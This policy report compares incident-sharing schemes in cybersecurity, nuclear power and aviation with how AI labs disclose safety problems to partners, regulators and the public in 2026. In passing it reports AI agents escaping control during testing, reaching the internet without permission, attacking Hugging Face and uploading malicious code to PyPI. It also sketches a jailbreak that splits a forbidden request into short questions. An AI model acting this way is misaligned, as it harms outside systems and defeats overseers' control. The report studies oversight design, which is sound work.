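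The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that works across sectors and launched in 2016. AIS passes indicators between participants' computers in real time. An indicator is a technical sign of an attack, such as an internet address that hackers use. CISA needs a company's consent to reveal the company's identity to other federal agencies.

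In September 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, who audits CISA, reported that the number of AIS participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022 and that the number of indicators they shared fell by 93%, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives yearly figures that confirm both numbers and cover two more years. The totals below also include defensive measures, such as ways of blocking an attack.

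| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume of shared items depends heavily on one or two contributors. It collapsed in 2022 largely because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million items, stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns. It recovered in 2024 mainly because one private cybersecurity platform joined that March and added more than 4 million items to each of two collections. Without that platform, the year's total would have been at most a little over 2 million.

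The inspector general partly blamed the loss of participants on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping them. CISA had also stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explaining why, and one major organisation found out about the service only through its own research. But the number of participants had already halved in 2021, so the pause in promotion can't explain most of the fall.

It is even harder to tell whether AIS prevented any attacks. For the 2025 review, the auditors asked 135 participants what they thought of the service. Only ten replied, all private organisations, and those the auditors interviewed found it useful. Participants who replied probably had a better opinion of AIS than those who had left the service or ignored the request. An earlier audit by DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. The service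 costs about $1 million a month to run.

IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) is more positive. It combines reviews by the inspectors general of several departments and the intelligence agencies, who concluded that sharing had improved over the previous two years. But Congress had asked them mainly to check compliance, such as whether agencies had adequate policies and removed personal details, and these checks don't measure whether sharing stops attacks. The report includes one judgment about value, from CISA, which stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024 after concluding that any assumed successes did not justify the cost of technology and staff.

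### The legal protection for sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. To qualify, they must follow set procedures and remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

The protections were due to end on 30 September 2025, and Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that they lapsed briefly that autumn and again early in 2026. Congress has since extended them to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend them through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee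 responsible for the law, is blocking a long extension unless it also bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

Thirty-five business associations argued in a letter to Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the law's certainty. But Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat information, saw less effect. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. Daniel wants Congress to renew the law, so he had no obvious reason to play down the damage. However, the lapses were short, and companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protections.

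The history of AIS also suggests that legal protection isn't enough. The service lost more than half its participants between 2020 and 2022, while the Act was fully in force.

It isn't clear how much the Act helps AI labs. Its definition of a threat indicator includes methods of defeating security controls, which might cover a jailbreak that attackers use to break into a computer system. The definition doesn't seem to cover a warning that a model could help someone make a dangerous biological virus, because the danger isn't to a computer system. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would add distillation attacks, in which someone copies a lab's model. Labs already warn each other about these attacks. The House bill would add a definition of AI.

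The Treasury Department has created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, where companies and agencies work together to find and fix software flaws quickly. Industry groups told House leaders that the administration itself says Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections.

Congress has made some reporting mandatory. Under a rule expected to take effect in early 2027, most larger companies in 16 critical sectors will have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has happened. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The rule applies once an attack has done real damage or put a system in actual jeopardy, so companies will still need voluntary channels to share information about most near misses.

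### Peer review at nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had dealt with a similar stuck valve 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island. That December, US nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect each other's plants.

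An INPO evaluation works roughly as follows:

1. A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities visits a plant, watches the operators and checks the equipment.
2. INPO presents its findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting.
3. It rates the plant from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst.
4. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the chief executives of other utilities, so that a badly run plant embarrasses its owner in front of people whose opinion matters to him.

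Insurance adds financial pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own, insures their plants against damage and has made access to INPO's evaluation reports a condition of cover.

US reactors became much more reliable after 1979. They produced under 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. INPO deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules in the same years, and utilities could make more money by keeping their reactors running. And because every US utility that operated a reactor joined INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members.

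### The warnings about Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a good test of INPO's influence, because its warnings there later became public. The fullest account is a letter marked "private and confidential" that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote in January 1988 to a committee of the board of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. Austin (1988), the utility's president, forwarded it to the NRC, as Pate had asked. Pate had an interest in showing that INPO had done its job, but Austin accepted that management was responsible and did not dispute the history:

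- **December 1984:** INPO found clear evidence that the plant's performance was declining. It told the chief executive that managers were unwilling to confront staff about poor work.
- **January 1986:** After an early re-inspection, INPO gave the plant its lowest rating. Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low".
- **April and May 1986:** Pate met the utility's two top executives privately about an error with the control rods, which regulate a reactor's power. He wrote again after another visit.
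- **October 1986:** INPO found improvement in some areas and raised the rating to 4.
- **24 March 1987:** The NRC received information that operators had been sleeping in the control room.
- **31 March 1987:** The NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

In response to INPO's pressure, the utility drew up an improvement programme in 1985 and, after the NRC had also pressed it, a more comprehensive one in 1986. It put the manager of a better-run plant in charge of both. But these changes had little effect on the night shift. When the utility interviewed staff after the shutdown, at least one person described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others reported video games and rubber-band fights.

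INPO's inspectors had correctly blamed weak supervision of the operators, but Pate's chronology does not mention operators sleeping before it reaches the shutdown. The utility had hired six General Electric engineers in late 1986 to make the operators more professional, and they saw what happened between inspections. They told the utility's managers, who did not fix the problem, and then told the NRC. The NRC ordered the shutdown a week after it received their report, according to an NRC notice. INPO had been warning the chief executive for more than two years but had no power to close the plant.

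The insurer doesn't seem to have forced the utility to act either. In November 1984 the utility had told INPO to send the insurer every evaluation report, so the insurer should have received the findings from all three inspections before the shutdown. But INPO kept its more subjective criticisms, such as those about accountability and company habits, out of the formal reports and gave them to executives separately. The insurer may therefore not have seen the most worrying ones. Pate did not ask the utility to give the insurer a copy of his full letter until January 1988, more than nine months after the shutdown.

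The NRC was also slow to act. It had fined the plant $200,000 in June 1986 for a series of operator errors, according to another NRC document, and its chairman had met privately with the chief executive that November. The regulator therefore had the power to act and its own evidence of bad management for at least nine months before it closed the plant. It seems to have waited for evidence as obvious as operators sleeping on duty. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) attributes the shutdown mainly to the operators' inattention and management's failure to identify and correct it.

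INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. The utility's first recovery plan mostly blamed the operators. In August 1987 Pate told the board's committee that the plan might satisfy the NRC but that any improvements probably wouldn't last. The utility still told the NRC that the problems lay mainly at the plant, and the NRC rejected this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), a spokesman called the NRC chairman's rebuke "the strongest tongue-lashing" he had heard the chairman give.

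Even then, INPO had trouble getting the facts. In September 1987 the utility's chief operating officer told Pate that a consulting firm had found no problem at head office. The next day the firm's president told Pate the opposite. In December the utility refused to let INPO see the interviews with operators and gave way only after Pate insisted. The interviews showed that the misconduct was worse than the utility had admitted to INPO.

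A later NRC assessment found that the utility produced a comprehensive response, in April 1988, only after considerable prodding by the regulator and other outside organisations. Publicity may also have helped. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, after Pate's criticisms had become public, according to testimony by TMIA (2019), a local nuclear safety campaign group. That was five days after the date on his letter to the NRC. But the plant had been closed for ten months by then, which would have been a good reason for him to resign even if the letter had stayed secret.

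### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

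The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had the scheme run by NASA, which has aviation experts but no power to punish pilots.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who makes a mistake or notices a hazard sends NASA a report. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may phone for details. They then remove anything that identifies the person, alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards, and add many of the reports to a public database.

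The FAA also offers limited immunity. If it finds out about a violation some other way, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no violation in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. This gives a pilot who flew at the wrong altitude a reason to report it even if nobody noticed, because the report protects the pilot from a penalty if the FAA finds out later. The FAA also learns about near misses it would otherwise never hear of.

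NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year, which is good evidence that aviation staff trust the scheme. The number of reports doesn't measure safety, because people choose what to report, and NASA warns against using it to estimate how often incidents happen. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but better aircraft, training and collision warnings have also contributed, so nobody can say how many crashes the reports prevented.

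### Boeing's meeting with American Airlines pilots

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. New flight software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

On 27 November, Boeing executives met leaders of the pilots' union at American Airlines, one of Boeing's biggest customers. The pilots were angry that Boeing had not told them about MCAS. One urged Boeing to seek an emergency order from the FAA for a software fix, which would probably have taken the aircraft out of service. Mike Sinnett, a Boeing vice-president, replied that nobody had yet concluded that MCAS alone caused the crash, and that Boeing did not want to rush the fix and get it wrong. He suggested the fix might be ready in about six weeks.

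It was still not ready on 10 March 2019, when a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so. It was May before the public heard what Boeing had told the pilots, through a recording one of them had secretly made of the meeting.

This was a good meeting by the standards of private safety meetings. The customers were experts who had found the right problem and asked for a strong remedy, and they had every reason to care because they flew the aircraft. But they couldn't examine the software and had no right to ground the fleet. Sinnett's argument for taking time was also reasonable, because a badly tested fix to flight software can kill people too. The meeting's weakness was that the company with the most to lose from a grounding decided how long a delay was acceptable.

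In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency could have overruled Boeing, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The estimate became public only a year later, at a congressional hearing. As at Peach Bottom, the regulator had private evidence of danger but did not step in until something worse happened.

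### Which conditions AI labs' channels meet

The channels that worked best tended to have a neutral host, protection for people who report, expert review, and a regulator that can act.

| Condition | Cybersecurity (AIS) | Nuclear power (INPO) | Aviation (NASA) | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral host | A federal agency | An industry body that inspects its members | An agency with no power to punish | The lab itself, or an industry body |
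| Protection | From liability, though temporary | Confidential reports and ratings | Limited immunity for individuals | Mostly confidentiality between companies |
| Expert review | Auditors criticised quality | Visiting teams from other plants | Aviation experts read reports | Good in some testing programmes, otherwise little |
| Regulator able to act | CISA mainly warns | The NRC can close a plant | The FAA can ground aircraft | No US agency licenses AI models |

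The labs come closest to these industries in their use of expert review. Security companies that test Anthropic's or OpenAI's models can judge some of the labs' claims for themselves, as INPO's teams could at nuclear plants. But those teams inspected how a whole plant worked, including whether its managers listened to bad news. The Frontier Model Forum has announced no comparable inspections for its members.

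INPO's model would be harder for AI labs to adopt than it was for utilities. In the 1980s an electricity company usually had a monopoly in its region, so Philadelphia Electric lost no customers by showing its control room to engineers from another state. If Google's engineers spent two weeks inside OpenAI, they would learn things that could help Google build a better model. An independent body could hire its own inspectors instead, but it would have to pay enough to compete with the labs for them.

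Frontier AI has no licensing regulator, and this matters even for voluntary schemes. Philadelphia Electric could ignore Pate for two years, but it could not reopen Peach Bottom without the NRC. The US government has used export controls to interrupt access to one of Anthropic's models, but those controls are imprecise and were designed for another purpose. No agency routinely decides whether a lab is fit to run its most dangerous tests.

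Protection for individuals would be the easiest condition to add. Labs could agree not to punish researchers who promptly report honest mistakes, such as leaving a test machine connected to the internet. The reports would go to a neutral body, which would remove the researcher's name and warn the other labs. The OpenAI team that saw an agent reach the internet in May 2026 could have reported it through a scheme like this. Anonymity would be harder to guarantee than in aviation, because NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, while staff at a handful of labs could often guess where a report came from.

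## Telling partners compared with telling the public

In November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI gave him this figure privately, and the public seems to have learned it only because he included it in the lawsuit. If OpenAI had told Microsoft instead, the figure would probably have stayed between the two companies.

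Labs can have good reasons to tell a few people something they keep from everyone else. Governments accept this, and under most of the rules they have written for AI labs since 2024, officials, business customers and the public get different documents.

### How the two kinds of channel differ

| | Telling partners | Telling the public |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Can include test logs, working jailbreaks and release dates | Usually a summary without dangerous or commercial details |
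| Speed | Within hours, if the lab chooses | Often on release day, or weeks after an incident |
| Who can check | The partner's engineers, if they have access | Anyone, but mostly against the released model and other published claims |
| Who can act | The partner, by withholding money, computing power or distribution | Customers, journalists, courts and lawmakers |
| Cost to the lab of misleading them | Lost trust, or a legal claim that the two sides may settle quietly | Lawsuits, penalties and bad press, if someone finds out |

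A lab can warn a partner faster than it can publish a report, because a public report usually needs editing and legal review first, and sometimes a software patch. But nothing forces the lab to warn the partner quickly, and after one of the 2026 break-ins the victim heard nothing for 12 weeks.

Penalties for misleading people matter most when those people can't check what they're told. A partner that catches a lab lying can sue for breach of contract, and an investor can sue for fraud even if the lab isn't publicly traded. But both have a reason to settle privately, because a public dispute would lower the value of their own stake. Microsoft, for example, might ask for and get better terms without outsiders learning why.

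The public has no contract with a lab, but state law protects people from deceptive businesses. The L.A. Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of unfair or fraudulent practices and of creating a public nuisance. His complaint relies partly on OpenAI's public assurances that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely.

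The state still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the news agency AFP that the company had taken thorough and transparent steps to understand and fix its models' behaviour. He added that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that all the main labs face, according to a Lithuanian TV3 report, *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*.

If OpenAI had given the same assurances only to Microsoft, Bonta would have had a much weaker claim that OpenAI misled the public. A lab that wants to avoid this kind of lawsuit can make its public statements more accurate, or it can say less in public.

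### The case for privacy

Some findings are dangerous to publish even after the lab has fixed the model. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a virus more contagious, for example, publishing the explanation would still help people who want to spread disease. By contrast, a software flaw needs to stay secret only until users have installed a patch, and trade secrets lose their value as rivals catch up.

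Labs also need their staff to be candid. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and two other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to bar five companies from building or deploying anything more capable than their current best models. Nagle reports in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* that the suit cites the companies' own warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. Company lawyers may well respond by advising safety teams to write vaguer warnings.

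That is a real drawback, but keeping documents private doesn't fully solve it, because courts can still obtain them, as Microsoft and OpenAI found when Elon Musk sued. Labs could also publish a good deal while protecting candour. They have a strong case for withholding employees' names, early guesses and working attacks, but a much weaker one for withholding the fact that a model failed a test.

### The case for publication

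When a lab publishes a claim, people with no obligations to the lab can test it. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a group that watches AI companies, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised for its latest models, including assessments of "loss of control". The alleged failure may have violated California's AI safety law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make this accusation without access to the models, by comparing OpenAI's promises with the documents on OpenAI's website.

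Publication also helps people the lab can't identify. For example, once Anthropic described its model's malicious upload to the PyPI software registry, anyone who had used the registry on the day of the upload could search their records.

Public anger can also prompt action from officials who have powers that partners lack. After the break-ins became public, California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation, and he and attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate the largest AI developers, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's first year under its new structure, reports that in October the FTC demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

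A public report can still be unreliable, because outsiders usually can't see test logs and a lab can bury a bad result in a long document. Labs also publish late. If the public first hears about a flaw on release day, people can complain about the release but can't prevent it.

### Laws that give each audience something different

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would still give fuller details to "trusted actors", such as their home governments. The commitments don't otherwise define that term, so a lab could include its biggest investor and exclude a critical researcher.

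Later laws are more specific about who gets what:

| Rule | Officials | Business customers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Fuller details, as appropriate | Nothing specific | How the company carries out its commitments |
| EU AI Act | Technical documents, including test results for the riskiest models; serious incidents without undue delay | Enough to understand a model's abilities and limits | A summary of the training data |
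| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Nothing specific | A safety framework, and a report by the time each new model is released |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Nothing specific | A safety framework |

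Under the EU AI Act, a lab must tell companies that build products on its model what the model can do and how to use it, but the detailed results of adversarial tests go to the EU's AI Office. The Act therefore doesn't give a partner such as Microsoft the test logs it would need to check a lab's safety claims, although a private contract could. Labs that sign the voluntary code accompanying the Act agree to send the AI Office a full safety report on each of their riskiest models and to publish a summary where necessary. The code also sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for first reports of serious incidents, depending on the harm.

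SB 53 lets a lab remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security from its public documents. The lab must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A lab that abuses redactions therefore takes some risk, because an investigator may later read the original.

The short deadlines apply to a narrow set of events. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events involving death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A dangerous flaw that testers find before release, and that has hurt nobody, would probably not count. The lab would have to address it in the report it publishes with the model.

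Laws like California's SB 53 can also lead labs to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with that law and Europe's code. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework. The new framework largely covers models that OpenAI releases to others, while the older one also covers those it uses internally. The older framework also commits OpenAI to working with third parties on tests, but the new one says only that the company "may" seek outside input. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the new framework, so the company has a good reason to keep the promises in it modest.

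### What changes when a lab sells shares to the public

A US stock market rule called Regulation FD limits what a listed company can tell selected investors. If the company gives important unpublished information to fund managers, analysts or shareholders who are likely to trade on it, it must also tell the public. It must do so at the same time if the disclosure was intentional, and generally within 24 hours if it was accidental.

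Suppose a listed lab tells three investment funds at a stakeholder meeting that its next model failed a safety test and will be two months late. The news would probably matter to other investors, so the lab would have to announce it publicly at the same time. The lab could avoid this if the funds first agreed to keep the news confidential, but insider-trading law would then generally stop the funds from trading the lab's shares until the news was public. A fund that wants to be free to sell its shares may therefore prefer not to hear about the failed test.

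Regulation FD is much less strict about partners who aren't investors. A lab can normally tell a customer, a supplier or a rival about a failed test without telling the public. Amazon is both a cloud supplier to Anthropic and a shareholder, so a careful lawyer would want a confidentiality agreement before any such conversation. The rule also covers only information that investors would consider important. A jailbreak that worries biologists might not affect the share price, and then Regulation FD would not require the lab to publish anything.

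Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public in mid-November 2026, and OpenAI hopes to do so in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). For now OpenAI can choose which investors to brief. On 10 November it told them that its quarterly revenue had risen by about half to $10 billion and that it had lost $10.9 billion on its operations. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports this from documents that The Wall Street Journal saw.

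Neither account of that presentation mentions safety, although it took place four months after OpenAI's agents attacked another company. This is weak evidence about what OpenAI tells investors, since financial journalists would focus on the financial figures anyway. But it fits the suspicion that meetings with investors are mostly about money.

### What OpenAI promised California

In October 2025 OpenAI wanted Bonta to let it restructure. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI agreed to. It includes private meetings and a public report:

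- Senior staff of the operating company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and more often if needed.
- Members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet it twice a year.
- OpenAI must work with the office on an agenda beforehand and give it timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission.
- The operating company must publish a report on that progress at least once a year.

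These terms are much firmer than those of the stakeholder meetings OpenAI announced in 2024. California Attorney General Bonta can also take a dispute about the agreement to a San Francisco court. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety.

The right to information is rather vague, because progress towards a mission could cover many things and the terms for the meetings don't mention test results or incidents. Bonta can demand documents and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense when OpenAI plans certain major changes, such as a change of control, but the agreement gives him no similar right after a safety incident.

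Timing is also a problem. If meetings are 91 days apart, there is only a 23% chance that one falls in the three weeks before a given release. OpenAI's agents were already reaching the internet without permission in May 2026, but it isn't public whether OpenAI told Bonta's office about this at a quarterly meeting before July.

Bonta's office eventually used stronger powers, serving a subpoena at the start of October. According to his complaint, OpenAI has responded to the office's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that's accurate, Bonta had trouble getting the facts even with subpoenas, and a partner at a briefing would have had less chance of getting them. But Bonta could respond by suing in public, which Microsoft or Thrive would be very reluctant to do.

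The first yearly report was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring, though the agreement doesn't specify an exact date. It had not appeared by early September, when Not For Private Gain published its review, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has released it since. The agreement doesn't require the report to cover incidents, so OpenAI could comply by describing new products and charitable grants. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain when its safety committee learned of each incident and what the committee did.

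### A committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release, which a partner at a briefing cannot do. Under the agreement with California, the operating company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. Microsoft's executives have no such duty and would have trouble justifying to their own shareholders a decision that ignored those shareholders' financial interests.

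The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Musk's case that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. He said its questions or requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, adds that Kolter reported no pushback.

The informal delays may be the more useful lesson. If a partner asks for more data at a briefing, OpenAI can promise to look into it and release the model anyway. When the committee asks, OpenAI's managers know a poor answer could lead to a formal halt, so they have a reason to delay the release until they can give a good one.

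Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee has real influence, though he has an interest in saying so. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, or how many releases it approved without changes. Two delays would suggest a strict committee if it had done five reviews, but might not if it had done 50.

The committee may also be able to do more than halt releases. The agreement describes a right to approve OpenAI's actions on safety and security, in both developing and releasing models. On a natural reading, the committee could have stopped the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI hasn't said publicly how it interprets that right. The contract that sets out the details must go to Bonta but doesn't have to be made public.

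The committee may also lack the staff to find dangerous tests on its own. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second director without a seat on the operating company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* points out that this met a requirement of the agreement about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano and Kolter can give the committee more independence, but two busy people can't read every alert from thousands of tests.

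### The White House's unpublished framework

Since August 2026 the US government has had its own procedure for reviewing powerful models before release. The companies know much more about it than the public does. President Trump ordered the review in June, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that it includes secret tests run by the National Security Agency. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, advises developers to allow up to 30 days in which the government could examine a model.

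The administration finished the framework by 1 August and discussed it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others three days later. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that companies would give the government access at least 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary, and the process would apply only to models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Skadden had described a period of up to 30 days, so the framework may have changed a maximum into a minimum, which would matter to a lab planning a launch. People who haven't seen the framework can't tell whether it did.

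Smaller companies and developers of open models were mostly absent from these talks. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. If it stays unpublished, a small company may have to guess at standards that its larger competitors have already discussed with officials.

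Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected that the public can't judge whether the government's tests are any good. Hiding the test questions is reasonable, since a lab could train its model to answer them. But that doesn't justify hiding which models the framework covers or what happens if one fails.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the government is choosing which companies can release products without Congress or the public knowing how it chooses. The government soon released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that nearly everything of interest was blacked out.

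At the end of October the administration refused to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog post that links to the government's letter, says that officials withheld all 30 records they had found, 60 pages in total. One of the records was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", so the framework was still secret in early November.

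The government reportedly relied on exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and privileged exchanges within the government. The last exemption seems weak if officials showed the same text to companies, because the text would then no longer be purely internal. Classification could be a stronger reason, especially for the tests, but it would be harder to defend for a whole framework that companies are supposed to follow.

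The White House has been more open about its later Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord's commitments to internal controls and outside checks. An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to review the audit reports. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists no duty to publish those reports and notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement.

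Officials met the companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027. Folha de Pernambuco's *gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. Unless the companies publish the audits, the public may learn that a company passed but not what the auditor checked.

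### Outside reviewers who can read everything

A lab can also let an outsider read the material it hides from the public. METR has done this with Anthropic's risk reports, which explain what harm the company thinks its models could do and why it considers the danger acceptable. The process works roughly like this:

1. Anthropic writes a full report, including sensitive details about its models and security.
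2. METR reads the full version in confidence and asks questions.
3. Anthropic publishes the report with the most sensitive parts removed.
4. METR publishes its own judgement of the report's reasoning and conclusions.

In October 2025, METR published its review of a pilot report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. The two documents together are more useful to an outsider than either alone because, unlike public readers, METR can tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one.

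METR also differs from a partner because its main product is its published judgement. It would lose credibility if people discovered that it had overlooked an obvious problem. Microsoft could read OpenAI's full test results and conclude that they were poor, but it would have no duty to publish that conclusion.

The arrangement still depends heavily on the lab. Anthropic writes the report, so METR may never hear about a test that Anthropic leaves out. METR also needs labs to keep giving it access, which could make it hesitate to publish a harsh review. A stronger arrangement would let the reviewer search the lab's records and publish a warning if the lab refused to answer a question.

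OpenAI has begun something closer to this. On 16 November 2026, the same day California sued, it announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and when the assessors may publish. The publication rules will matter most. If OpenAI can delay publication of a finding only while it repairs a flaw, outsiders will eventually learn about it. If it can block publication altogether, the assessors will be able to do little more than a partner could to inform the public.

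### One flaw in every channel

Suppose a lab plans to release a model in three weeks. One of its testers finds that if she splits a forbidden request into short questions, the model gives her a working plan for breaking into a bank. The method works in 18 of 20 attempts, and engineers think fixing the flaw will take five weeks. The lab must delay the model by at least two weeks or release it with a known flaw.

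The table assumes that the lab has every channel described so far, though no real lab does.

| Channel | Who learns what, and when | Can they check it? | Can they act on it? | Does anyone outside learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder meeting | Partners and investors, if a meeting falls in time and managers mention the flaw | No | Only by persuasion | Probably not |
| Contract with a cloud partner | The partner, if its contract covers test results | Yes, if its safety staff can use the model | It may decline to sell the model | Probably not |
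| Joint safety board | The partner's reviewers, from test papers before release | Yes | Perhaps, depending on unpublished voting rules | Probably not |
| Frontier Model Forum | Rival labs, when the lab chooses to share the method | Yes, on their own models | They can fix their own models | At most a general summary |
| Early access | Selected companies, if they find the flaw or the lab tells them | Yes, if their terms allow such tests | They can stop using the model | Only if someone publishes it |
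| Lab's safety committee | Its members, if managers tell them | They can ask for more data | Yes, they can halt the release | Perhaps years later, in court |
| Meetings with California | The attorney general's office, with a 23% chance of a scheduled meeting before release | It can ask questions or issue a subpoena | It can sue | Yes, if it sues |
| Incident reports in California and New York | Probably nobody, because the flaw has harmed no one | – | – | – |
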